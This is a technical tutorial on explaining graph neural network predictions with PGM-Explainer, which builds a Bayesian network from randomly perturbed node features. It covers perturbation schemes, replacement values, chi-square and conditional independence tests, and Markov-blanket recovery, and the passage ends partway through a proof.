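# Explaining a model's prediction with a Bayesian network learned from perturbed inputs

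## What is a Bayesian-network explanation of a prediction?

A Bayesian-network explanation is a small probability model that describes how one prediction of a larger model depends on the parts of that model's input. It suits cases where the user can run the larger model but cannot inspect its workings. For example, a model bought by a trading platform might label one of the platform's accounts untrustworthy. The platform's staff can change the data about the account and its trading partners, rerun the model and see whether the label changes. They want to learn from these reruns which parts of the data affected the label and how those parts worked together.

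Most explanation methods identify which features mattered to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) phrases the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?", and the methods it surveys answer with one number per feature. A Bayesian network also shows how the features combine. The best-known method of this kind is PGM-Explainer (Vu and Thai, 2020), which was proposed for graph neural networks. PGM stands for probabilistic graphical model, the family that includes Bayesian networks. LINDA-BN and LaPLACE are similar methods for tabular data. The target prediction, written t, is the single output that the user wants to explain.

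### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, edges that join some of them, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In one of Vu and Thai's datasets, the nodes are 3,783 accounts on a Bitcoin trading platform, the edges are ratings that members gave one another, and each node's features include the average rating the account gave. In node classification, the network assigns a class to each node, which in this dataset is trustworthy or not trustworthy. In graph classification, it assigns one class to the whole graph, such as the digit in a handwritten image that has been converted to a graph.

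*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) divides each layer of the network into three operations. The network first computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current representations, which are initially the nodes' features. It then aggregates the messages each node receives from its neighbours, for instance by adding them up. Finally, it combines this aggregate with the node's own representation to produce a new one. This procedure is commonly called message passing. For graph classification, a further function, such as a sum or a mean, pools the final representations of all nodes into one (Hua, Luan and colleagues, 2022, *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models*).

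The number of layers limits how far information can travel. After one layer, a node's representation depends on the node itself and its neighbours. A second layer brings in nodes two edges away, because the neighbours' representations now contain information from their own neighbours. In general, L layers bring in nodes up to L edges away (the L-hop neighbourhood), and nothing farther away can affect the node's predicted class. Vu and Thai's node-classification models have three layers, so explaining a node's class only requires looking at nodes within three edges of it. In graph classification, the number of layers doesn't reduce the number of nodes to consider, because the pooling step takes in every node.

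### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second, and the second is a child of the first. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The Bayesian network is separate from the graph that a graph neural network takes as input. Its arrows stand for statistical dependences, while the edges in the input graph are pieces of data, such as ratings.

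Take a car that sometimes fails to start. A flat battery can cause this, and so can an empty tank. A flat battery also dims the headlights, and a car that fails to start makes its owner late for work. That gives five yes-or-no variables and four arrows: from battery to failure, from tank to failure, from battery to headlights and from failure to lateness. Suppose that the battery is flat on 10% of mornings and the tank empty on 10%, independently of each other, and that the table for failure looks like this:

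| Battery flat | Tank empty | Probability that the car fails to start |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 5% |
| yes | no | 90% |
| no | yes | 90% |
| yes | yes | 99% |

Multiplying the matching entries from the five tables gives the probability of any combination of values for all five variables. The tables need ten numbers in total, while a distribution over five yes-or-no variables with no structure would need 31.

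Two variables are pairwise independent when the value of one gives no information about the other, with nothing else held fixed. They are conditionally independent when this is true once the values of certain other variables are known. Neither property implies the other. The battery and the tank are pairwise independent, but they become related once the car has failed to start. The probability that the battery is flat is then 43%. It drops to 11% if the owner finds the tank empty, because the empty tank already accounts for the failure, and rises to 67% if there is fuel in the tank. Dim headlights and a failure to start are related because a flat battery leads to both, but once the state of the battery is known, the headlights give no further information about whether the car will start.

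An arrow in a fitted network need not run from cause to effect. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, show that a chain X → Z → Y and a fork X ← Z → Y imply exactly the same independences, so no set of independence tests can distinguish them. Two arrows that meet at a common effect, as the arrows from battery and tank do, leave a pattern that neither a chain nor a fork can produce.

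The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once their values are known, makes it independent of all the rest. In a network that represents the distribution exactly, the blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. In the example, the battery has no parents, so its blanket contains its two children, failure and headlights, and the tank, which is the other parent of failure. The drop from 43% to 11% shows that the tank belongs in the blanket, even though it is pairwise independent of the battery. Lateness is not in the blanket because it gives no further information about the battery once we know whether the car started. An explanation needs the blanket of the target prediction t, because it holds all the information about t that the other variables contain.

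A Bayesian network is a perfect map of a distribution when its graph implies exactly the independences that hold in it. Removing the arrow from battery to headlights would make the graph imply a false independence, and adding one from tank to headlights would hide a true one. Some distributions have no perfect map. For example, suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end, and each switch is up half of the time at random. Neither switch's position alone gives any information about the lamp, but the two together determine whether it is on. A graph without arrows would wrongly make the lamp independent of the pair of switches, and any arrow would hide a pairwise independence that holds. Vu and Thai acknowledge that a perfect map may not exist, but they assume that one does for the data PGM-Explainer produces. This assumption is called faithfulness, and their proof that the method keeps the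 target prediction's whole Markov blanket depends on it.

### One weight per part, or a table

The usual alternative is simpler. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits an interpretable model to the behaviour of a classifier in the neighbourhood of one input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share one form, which they named additive feature attribution:

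g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is 1 when part i of the input is present and 0 when it is missing, and φᵢ is the weight of that part. A word is missing when it is deleted from the text, and an image patch is missing when LIME replaces it with an average of its surroundings. LIME finds the weights by linear regression on altered inputs, and counts those close to the original more heavily. Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, adds the parts one at a time, measures how much the output changes when each part is added, and averages that change over all possible orders.

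One weight per part cannot express every way in which parts combine. Take two models whose input has two parts, a and b. The "both" model outputs 1 only when a and b are both present, and the "either" model outputs 1 when at least one of them is. For an input that contains both parts the two models give the same output, 1, and SHAP gives the same explanation, a weight of 0.5 for each part. In the "both" model a part changes the output only if it arrives second, and in the "either" model only if it arrives first, and each happens in half of the orders. Now let a Bayesian network have arrows from a and b to the prediction, and let altering a part count as removing it. The rows of the prediction's table come out differently:

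| a altered | b altered | Prediction changes in the "both" model | Prediction changes in the "either" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

Unlike the pair of weights, the table shows that altering b in the "either" model has an effect only when a is altered too.

Such combinations are particularly important in graphs. Ying and colleagues mention tasks in which an edge matters only when another path closes a cycle with it, so a sum of separate contributions cannot capture the effect. Vu and Thai argue that additive methods assume the input features are linearly independent. This claim seems too strong for SHAP, because Lundberg and Lee define its weights for nonlinear models as well, and treat independent features and a linear model as optional assumptions that simplify the computation. An additive explanation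 does lose detail when it summarizes a model, as the "both" and "either" models show, and this loss is enough to justify using a table.

If a prediction has k yes-or-no parents, its table needs 2ᵏ rows, so ten parents mean 1,024 rows where an additive explanation has ten weights. Each row also needs its own share of the data. The network therefore has to stay small to be readable or even estimable, and Vu and Thai cap the number of variables in it. A network explanation also depends on the user's choices, as additive explanations do. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of this kind of disagreement to unstated choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Someone who fits a Bayesian network must likewise choose how to alter the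 input and how large a change in the prediction counts.

### PGM-Explainer's own example

Vu and Thai illustrate their method, PGM-Explainer, on an artificial graph. They joined a random network of 300 nodes to 80 copies of a five-node pattern and added some random edges. A graph neural network then had to classify each node by its role in the graph. The prediction to be explained is that E, a node in one of the patterns, belongs to the class "purple". E's position among the pattern's five nodes determines its class, so those five nodes are known in advance to be the correct explanation. PGM-Explainer found all five. Its Bayesian network gives a 47.2% probability that E is classed "purple" when nothing is known about the other nodes, and 65.8% once the state of a neighbouring node A is known.

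These percentages estimate how often E keeps its class across many randomly altered versions of the graph. They are not the graph neural network's confidence in its original prediction. The "state" of A covers both whether A's features were altered and whether A's predicted class changed, so the rise from 47.2% to 65.8% does not isolate the effect of A's features on E.

Vu and Thai designed the pattern so that the neighbouring nodes A, B and C each give little information about E's role on their own, but together can determine it fully. A table with a row for each combination of states can represent this, though the fitted tables may not do so correctly. A referee in the NeurIPS reviews of *PGM-Explainer* (2020) found the conditional probabilities in this example very helpful, but objected that the experiments only checked which nodes appeared in the explanations and never verified the dependencies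 between them.

A second example in the same paper illustrates the Markov blanket. For the predicted class of node C, the fitted network has the arrows B → C, B → D, D → E, C → A and E → A. The blanket of C is its parent B, its child A, and A's other parent, E. A reader who looked only at the arrows touching C would miss E, because no arrow joins E and C.

PGM-Explainer arrives at such a network in three steps:

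1. It generates data. It alters the features of randomly chosen nodes, runs the graph neural network on the result, and records which nodes it altered and which predictions changed. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.
2. It selects variables. Statistical tests, usually chi-square tests, pick out the variables related to the target prediction.
3. It fits a Bayesian network to the selected variables, using the BIC score, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

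In its second step, PGM-Explainer selects variables using only pairwise tests, as Vu and Thai stress. One optional variant uses conditional tests after selection, to decide which of the selected variables become parents of the target prediction. Descriptions of the second step often get this wrong. Jiang and Ding (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, list "conditional independence tests" in their pseudocode for the method, but the computation they describe is one chi-square test per node, between whether that node was altered and whether the target prediction responded, with nothing else held fixed. Part of the confusion may come from the output. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists the method's explanation as a "DAG of conditional dependence" (a DAG is a directed graph without cycles), which is a fair description of the finished network but not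 of the tests used to choose its variables.

The difference affects which variables are kept. When the target is the car's failure to start, a pairwise test keeps the headlights because dim headlights and failure go together, while a conditional test that held the battery fixed would drop them. When the target is the battery, a pairwise test finds no relation to the tank and so misses a member of the Markov blanket. PGM-Explainer's general form compensates with a second round of pairwise tests for variables related to those the first round kept. This recovers the tank, which is related to the failure, but lateness also stays in, although it is not needed in the blanket.

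## How do perturbed inputs become a table of data?

PGM-Explainer starts with one input graph and one prediction, but statistical tests need many observations, so it makes randomly altered copies of the graph. Each copy adds one row to a table, and the later steps of the method use only this table.

### The sampling procedure

Vu and Thai fix a probability p between 0 and 1 and a number of samples, n. For each sample, the explainer does the following:

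1. It draws a random bit s_v for each node v. This perturbation indicator is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the bits for the other nodes.
2. It copies the original graph and, in the copy, replaces the features of every node whose bit is 1. The edges stay as they were.
3. It runs the model on the altered copy.
4. It compares the new prediction with the original one. The prediction-change indicator is 1 if the two differ by more than a set amount, and 0 otherwise.
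5. It writes the bits into the table as a new row.

Each sample requires one run of the model. Vu and Thai used 400 samples per explanation for the handwritten digits, 1,000 for the Bitcoin accounts and between 800 and 4,000 for their artificial graphs. PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph neural networks, includes its own version of the method. According to *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.explain.pgm_explainer*, this version uses 100 samples by default, and each node has a 50% chance of being altered.

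Vu and Thai require only that the new prediction differ "significantly" from the old one. For node classification, PyTorch Geometric counts a change when the predicted probability of the class being explained falls by more than 0.1. For graph classification, it instead ranks the samples by how far the probability fell and marks the top eighth as changed.

Each sample should start from a fresh copy of the original graph. *pgm_explainer.py*, a third-party version of the node explainer on GitHub, appears not to make this copy when the data are in main memory rather than on a graphics card. The code writes each replacement into the original features, so changes accumulate from sample to sample, while the recorded bits describe only the latest ones.

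### A running example

In this example, a graph has four accounts, A, B, C and D, which are unrelated to the nodes in Vu and Thai's pattern. Each account has one feature, a warning flag, and all four flags equal 1. A model classes the whole group as fraudulent if A's flag is 1, or if B's and C's flags are both 1. It ignores D's flag. The explainer alters each account with probability p = 1/2 by setting its flag to 0.

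The original prediction is "fraudulent". It survives as long as A's flag is intact or B's and C's both are, so it changes exactly when A is altered and at least one of B and C is too. Six rows of the table might look like this:

| Sample | s_A | s_B | s_C | s_D | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
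| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Samples 3 and 4 differ only in C, and that difference determines whether the prediction changes. A is altered with probability 1/2, and at least one of B and C is altered with probability 3/4, so the prediction changes with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. Equivalently, six of the 16 possible bit patterns change the prediction. With four nodes, a user could try all 16 patterns instead of sampling, but with 30 nodes there are more than a billion patterns.

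### One bit per node or two

The running example uses the encoding for graph classification. Each node has one column, which holds s_v, and one more column holds the change in the graph's prediction. A graph with |V| nodes therefore gives a table of n rows and |V| + 1 columns. For the four accounts, 1,000 samples would give 1,000 rows and 5 columns.

Node classification needs a different encoding because the model makes a prediction for every node. Vu and Thai give each node v a variable that holds two bits: whether the explainer altered v's features, and whether v's own predicted class changed. The variable has four possible states, which PyTorch Geometric stores as the numbers 1, 2, 11 and 12:

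| Features of v altered | Prediction for v changed | Code |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 2 |
| yes | no | 11 |
| yes | yes | 12 |

Suppose a row for four nodes A to D reads 11, 2, 1, 12. This means the explainer altered A and D in that sample, and the predictions for B and D changed. The table has n rows and one column for each node in the target's L-hop neighbourhood, which includes the target. The target's column already records the change in its prediction, so the table needs no extra column.

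Vu and Thai pair the bits because a node's features influence predictions for other nodes, and changes elsewhere in the graph influence the prediction for the node itself. The pairing also allows the same table to be used to explain several nodes, since one run of the model returns predictions for all of them. However, a test on the combined variable cannot show which of its two bits is related to the target.

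### What the random bits establish

A random number generator sets the bits s_A to s_D, so nothing in the graph or the model can influence them. The table therefore records a randomised experiment. In the running example, the prediction changes in 75% of the samples with A altered and in none of the others. For B and C, the figures are 50% and 25%. For D, they are 37.5% in both cases. Apart from chance variation, s_v and the change in the graph's prediction can be related only if altering v affects the model's output.

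These differences are averages over the random alterations of the other nodes. Altering B alone never changes the prediction, but B has an effect of 25 percentage points because half of the samples also alter A, and half of those leave C intact, in which case the prediction depends on B.

Data collected from real groups of accounts would not support the same conclusion. If accounts in D's position tended to have a warning flag whenever those in A's position did, D's flag would be correlated with the label "fraudulent" even though the model ignores it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true feature of an object from the value that someone feeds into the model. Feeding in a different value is an intervention, and its effect shows only how the model behaves. If altering an account's average rating changes its label,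 then the model uses the rating, but an account's ratings may still have nothing to do with whether it is trustworthy.

In node classification, only one of each node's two bits is randomised. The other, which records whether the node's own prediction changed, is an outcome of the experiment, like the change in the target's prediction. If altering A changes the predictions for both B and the target, B's variable becomes related to the target's even when B's features have no effect on the target's prediction, and the tests may wrongly select B.

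Failing to find a relation is weaker evidence than finding one. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant when setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the output unchanged. PGM-Explainer compares the original value with only one kind of replacement, so a node that seems irrelevant may matter under another kind.

### What to put in place of the features

Most models need a number in every position of the input, so an explainer cannot leave a feature out. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as different ways of simulating removal, and one of the main differences between them is the value that replaces a removed feature. One referee of Vu and Thai's paper asked why they had chosen their form of perturbation and what the alternatives were.

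Vu and Thai set the features of an altered node to the mean over all nodes. PyTorch Geometric offers the mean, zero and the maximum, but its default is to replace every feature with a random 0 or 1. These options give very different results for the four accounts:

| Replacement | What it assumes about a missing feature | Chance of a change in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 means "no information" | 37.5% |
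| Mean over nodes | a missing node resembles the average node | 0% |
| Maximum | the largest value is neutral | 0% |
| Random 0 or 1 | either value is equally likely | 10.9% |

All four flags equal 1, so their mean and maximum are also 1, and replacing a flag with either value leaves the graph unchanged. The explainer would record alterations that never happened and find no relevant node. With random values, an altered flag keeps its original value half the time, which weakens every relation in the table. The model is the same in all four rows.

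Zero works well here because a flag of 0 means no warning. For the handwritten digits, where each node is a small region of the image and its features are the region's brightness and position, neither zero nor the mean is an obvious way to remove a piece of a digit. Setting the features to zero makes the region black but also moves it to the origin of the coordinates. Setting them to their means gives the region an average brightness and moves it towards the middle of the image.

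The mean in PyTorch Geometric is also unusual because the code averages all nodes and features together instead of averaging each feature separately. Suppose accounts have two features, an average rating of about 2 on a scale that ends at 10, and a vote count of about 100. An altered account would get about 51 for both, which is impossible for a rating. The maximum has the same problem.

Other options stay closer to the original values. PyTorch Geometric has a mode that adds random noise of up to 5% of a feature's largest value. *pgm_explainer.py* can multiply each feature by a random factor between 0 and 2, which leaves zero values unchanged. These options measure how sensitive the prediction is to changes in a feature's value, rather than the effect of removing the feature.

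A replacement can also come from data. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) distinguishes methods that draw the missing values without regard to the features that remain from methods that draw values to fit them. Janzing and colleagues defend the former with a simple example. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₁. In the data the two are always equal, and each is 1 half of the time. If PGM-Explainer altered the input (1, 1) under each scheme, the prediction would change this often:

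| Altered | Values drawn without regard to the rest | Values drawn to fit the rest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 50% | 0% |
| x₂ only | 0% | 0% |
| both | 50% | 50% |

When an input's new value must be consistent with the other inputs, altering one input alone has no effect, because the other input determines its value. The columns for x₁ and x₂ then have the same relation to the prediction, although the model ignores x₂. SHAP weights computed this way have the same flaw and give each input 0.25.

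Covert and colleagues nevertheless argue for values that fit the rest of the input, because they consider this the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The two sides seem to be answering different questions. Fitted values show what information a feature carries about the prediction, including information that other features duplicate, while unfitted values show which inputs the model responds to. A user who wants to understand a particular model usually needs unfitted values. PGM-Explainer uses only unfitted values, but they create inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

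### Inputs unlike the training data

A model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a special "mask" symbol. The symbol never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as its random initial weights. Every explanation compares the model's output for the real word with that arbitrary output.

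Their experiments suggest that the problem matters in practice. They deleted random words from texts in five ways and measured the classifiers' accuracy. On one dataset, replacing the words with zeros gave an accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than replacing them with the mask symbol. Each method deleted the same words, so the gap came from the replacement.

In a graph, hiding part of the input removes information, but it can also shrink the messages passed between nodes, and the prediction may change because of the shrinkage. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, studied explainers that hide an edge by multiplying its messages by a number between 0 and 1. If the hidden edges carry 30% of the total squared size of the messages in a layer, at most 70% of the total remains when the multiplier is 0, and at most 77.5% when it is 0.5. The difference in size grew from layer to layer,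 and it appeared even when the researchers kept exactly the edges known to be the correct explanation. Luo and colleagues worked with edges, but setting a node's features to zero should have a similar effect. Mean replacement probably shrinks messages too, because the average of several different vectors has a smaller squared length than the vectors have on average.

Unfamiliar inputs can also hide a real effect. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a molecule that a model reasonably labels mutagenic because it contains an amino group. Given only a harmless carbon–chlorine fragment of the molecule, the model still predicted "mutagenic". A perturbation table would record no change for that sample, as if the amino group did not matter.

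Vu and Thai want the altered graphs to be close to the original, but with 100 nodes and p = 1/2, about 96% of samples alter between 40 and 60 nodes. LIME gives less weight to samples far from the original input, whereas PGM-Explainer weights every sample equally.

Hase and colleagues argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in confidence. They therefore reject one common form of the objection, that nobody can tell whether the drop came from the missing information or from the strangeness of the input. Their argument supports reading the table as an accurate record of what the model does, but it doesn't show that this record is what the user wanted to know. They themselves conclude that such explanations mislead, because people expect them to reflect what the model learned from data.

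Their remedy is to include altered inputs in training. This improved accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by only 0.7 points on average. The trading platform can't use this remedy because it bought its model and can only run it. *GInX-Eval* also relies on retraining, to score explanations after removing edges, but a retrained model is not the one whose prediction needed explaining.

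Some remedies do not change the model. One is to have a generative model fill the gaps with realistic content, but this can restore what the explainer removed. In the data that Fang and colleagues discuss, molecules with chlorine always also contain an amino group, so a generative model tends to add one to the harmless fragment. They prefer to give less weight to altered graphs that look atypical, or to alter only a small part of the graph at a time, since they found that the shift away from the data grows roughly with the number of alterations. Luo and colleagues replace each message with a random one of the same size. Averaged over eight benchmarks, their method's recall of the correct edges was 8.67% better than the best competitor's.

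How much realism matters for a Bayesian network is less certain. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) found in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* that as their samples became more like real data, a simple linear explanation became more like one fitted to real data. They concede that this may seem somewhat trivial. It confirms that the sampling scheme shapes the explanation, but it cannot establish which explanation is right. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) still lists unfamiliar inputs among the key challenges for methods that alter graphs. For PGM-Explainer, a precaution that needs little computation would be to give each altered node the features of another node, picked at random from real data. Each node's features would then be realistic in themselves, though they might not suit its neighbours.

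## How does a test decide which nodes to keep?

The perturbation table has a column for every node the explainer altered, but many of those nodes may have no effect on the target prediction. The model in the running example ignores account D, yet in a table of 200 samples, the prediction will usually change slightly more or less often when D is altered than when it is intact. The explainer therefore needs a rule for separating real differences from accidental ones, usually the chi-square test.

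### The chi-square test

Suppose the explainer draws 200 samples for the four accounts, and every count happens to equal its long-run average. The table for B is then:

| | Prediction changed | Prediction unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B altered | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| B intact | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 75 | 125 | 200 |

The four inner cells contain the observed counts. The test compares them with expected counts, which are the averages we would see if altering B made no difference. The prediction changed in 75 of the 200 samples, or 37.5%, so we would then expect a change in about 37.5% of each row's samples. A cell's expected count is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of samples. Each row has 100 samples, so its expected counts are 100 × 75 / 200 = 37.5 changes and 62.5 non-changes.

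The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts O and the expected counts E, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Each of the four cells differs from its expected count by 12.5. The two cells in the "changed" column contribute 12.5² / 37.5 = 4.17 each, and the two in the other column contribute 12.5² / 62.5 = 2.5 each, so the statistic is 13.3.

Whether 13.3 is large depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary once the totals are known. In a table with two rows and two columns, one count determines the other three, so there is one degree of freedom. A table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. Chance tends to make the statistic larger when more cells can vary, so a bigger table needs a bigger statistic to be convincing.

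The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the two variables are in fact independent. For 13.3 with one degree of freedom, it is about 0.00026. If B were irrelevant, only about one table in 3,800 would look this lopsided. The explainer keeps a node when the p-value is below the significance threshold. A common threshold is 0.05, which corresponds to a statistic of 3.84 at one degree of freedom. The four accounts compare as follows:

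| Account | Changes in 100 samples with it altered | Changes in 100 samples with it intact | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 0 | 120 | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| B | 50 | 25 | 13.3 | 0.00026 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 13.3 | 0.00026 |
| D | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 1 |

Real counts are whole numbers, so D might have 38 changes against 37. Its statistic would then be 0.02 and its p-value 0.88. The explainer keeps A, B and C and drops D, which matches the model's rule.

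The statistic depends on the strength of the relation and, if the percentages stay the same, is proportional to the number of samples. With 50 samples, B would score 3.3, for a p-value of 0.07, and the explainer would drop it. With 1,000 samples, B would score 66.7. The statistic also doesn't depend on the direction of the effect, because it squares the gaps. A node whose alteration made the prediction more stable would pass the test just as easily.

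The p-value is an approximation that is inaccurate for small counts. *Chi-Square Test*, a page in the manual for the causal-discovery program Tetrad, gives a common rule of thumb that most cells should have an expected count of at least 5. The smallest expected count for B is 37.5, so the approximation is safe here. Software may also adjust the statistic. By default, the Python library SciPy applies a continuity correction, which moves each observed count in a two-by-two table 0.5 closer to its expected count and lowers B's statistic from 13.3 to 12.3.

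Node classification uses larger tables because each node's variable has four states. A test between two nodes uses a 16-cell table with nine degrees of freedom, and the statistic must exceed 16.9 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

### Fixing other variables

A pairwise test doesn't show whether a variable matters directly or only through another variable. The headlights, for example, are related to a failure to start only through the battery. To check for a direct link, we have to compare mornings when the battery was in the same state.

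A conditional chi-square test sorts the samples into strata, one for each combination of values of the fixed variables. It builds a separate table for each stratum and computes the expected counts from that stratum's totals. In the version that Averin and colleagues describe, the test then sums the statistics and the degrees of freedom across all strata.

The test on B can be repeated with A fixed. In the 100 samples that leave A intact, the prediction never changes, so they give no information about B. Among the 100 samples that alter A, the prediction changes in all 50 with B altered and in 25 of the 50 with B intact. The statistic for these 100 samples is 33.3, well above the 13.3 from the pairwise test, because fixing A sets aside the samples in which B could not have affected the prediction.

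Fixing an irrelevant variable has the opposite effect. If the test fixes D as well as A, the statistic stays at 33.3, but the samples fall into four strata instead of two. The nominal degrees of freedom rise from two to four, which makes the p-value about 18 times as large. B's relation to the prediction is strong enough that the test still detects it, but the test might miss a weaker one.

With m yes-or-no variables fixed there are 2ᵐ strata, and the data soon run out. For 200 samples and two-by-two tables, the averages are:

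| Fixed variables | Strata | Samples per stratum | Samples per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With four fixed variables, the average cell already has fewer than the 5 samples that the rule of thumb calls for. The problem is worse in node classification, where each variable has four states. Fixing three of these variables gives 64 strata of 16 cells each, or 1,024 cells, which is more than the 1,000 samples that Vu and Thai drew for each Bitcoin account.

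The strata can also be uneven, which an average doesn't show. In 200 mornings of the car example, the tank is empty on about 20, and the battery is flat on about two of those. A test that conditions on the tank, the headlights and the failure to start divides those two mornings further.

An example in *Source code for castle.common.independence_tests*, from the causal discovery library gCastle, shows how quickly the degrees of freedom grow as more variables are fixed. It draws 2,500 rows of four unrelated variables with five values each and applies a close relative of the chi-square test to two of them. With nothing fixed, the test has 16 degrees of freedom and the statistic is 20.6. Fixing one other variable raises the degrees of freedom to 80 and the statistic to 90.5, and fixing both raises them to 400 and 429.1. The p-value stays between 0.15 and 0.20, which is reasonable for unrelated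 variables. But a real relation that added 30 to the statistic would be obvious with 16 degrees of freedom and easy to miss with 400. Averin and colleagues describe this loss of power as rapid.

Vu and Thai describe another way to combine the strata, which is to run a separate test in each one and call the variables dependent if any test finds a relation. This rule makes false alarms more likely. At a threshold of 0.05, a single test has a 5% chance of finding a relation between two unrelated variables, but the chance that at least one test does so is about 34% with eight tests and 81% with 32. So a conditional test with many strata tends either to miss real relations or to report false ones, depending on how it combines the strata.

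The 2ᵐ strata increase the amount of data the test needs more than they increase its computing time. A program can count the samples in one pass through the table and skip combinations that never occur, so it never handles more strata than there are samples.

### Finding the blanket with conditional tests

Conditional tests can find the Markov blanket of the target prediction t directly. The classic method is the Grow-Shrink algorithm of Margaritis and Thrun, in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods*. It builds up a set S, which is empty at the start:

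1. In the growing phase, it looks for a variable outside S that depends on t when the variables in S are fixed, and adds it to S. It repeats this until no such variable is left.
2. In the shrinking phase, it looks for a variable in S that is independent of t when the rest of S is fixed, and removes it. It again repeats this until no such variable is left.

Suppose the target is the battery and the algorithm examines the tank, lateness, failure and headlights in that order. It leaves out the tank at first, because the tank and the battery are pairwise independent. It adds lateness, because a flat battery makes the owner late more often, and then failure and headlights, because each gives further information about the battery. On a second pass it adds the tank, because the test now conditions on failure, and the battery and the tank are dependent once failure is known. In the shrinking phase,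 the algorithm removes lateness, which is independent of the battery given the other three variables. The remaining variables, failure, headlights and tank, are exactly the battery's blanket.

The order in which the algorithm examines variables affects how many tests it runs. If it had examined failure before lateness, lateness would never have entered S. Variables like the tank, related to the target only through a shared child, tend to enter S late. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) reports that the designers of a later algorithm, IAMB, criticised Grow-Shrink for this delay because it leads to extra tests in both phases. IAMB chooses the next candidate by how much information it adds to the variables already in the set.

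Vu and Thai reject Grow-Shrink for PGM-Explainer partly because, they write, the number of conditional tests can be exponential in the number of variables, n. That objection seems mistaken for finding a single Markov blanket, which Margaritis and Thrun say takes a number of tests proportional to n. Their exponential figure, on the order of n² + nb²2ᵇ tests, where b is the size of the largest blanket, is for learning an entire network, which requires testing pairs of variables against many subsets of their blankets. PGM-Explainer doesn't need the entire network at this stage.

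Vu and Thai's other reason, that the tests need too much data, is stronger. If a blanket has ten yes-or-no members, each test in the shrinking phase must fix at least nine variables, which splits the data into at least 512 strata. The smallest sample they used for their artificial graphs was 800, which gives fewer than two samples per stratum on average.

Recent measurements confirm that Grow-Shrink makes many errors on limited data. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) tested it on artificial datasets of 1,000 samples with known Markov blankets. With 40 candidate variables, it found 69% of the blanket on average, and 84% of the variables it returned belonged there. With 200 candidates, those figures were 75% and 57%. These results are only loosely comparable to PGM-Explainer's use of the algorithm, because the datasets contained continuous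 variables and many of the blankets were large.

### Using pairwise tests only

PGM-Explainer avoids conditional tests at this stage by accepting any set that contains the blanket, even if it includes other nodes. Vu and Thai point out that such a set is enough for an explanation because it contains all the available information about t. For the battery, adding lateness to failure, headlights and tank loses no information.

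To build such a set, Vu and Thai define S(v) as the set of all variables that are pairwise dependent on v. It includes v itself, since every variable depends on itself. They then define the candidate set U(t) as the union of S(v) over all v in S(t):

U(t) = ⋃ S(v), for v in S(t)

The explainer finds every variable related to t, then every variable related to any of those. The resulting set, U(t), contains the Markov blanket of t if the variables have a perfect map (Theorem 1 in the paper).

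The proof goes through the three kinds of variable that a blanket can contain:

- **A parent of t.** An arrow joins it to t. In a perfect map, two variables joined by an arrow are always pairwise dependent, so the parent belongs to S(t). Every member of S(t) is also in U(t), because it belongs to its own set S(v).
- **A child of t.** An arrow again joins it to t, so the same argument applies.
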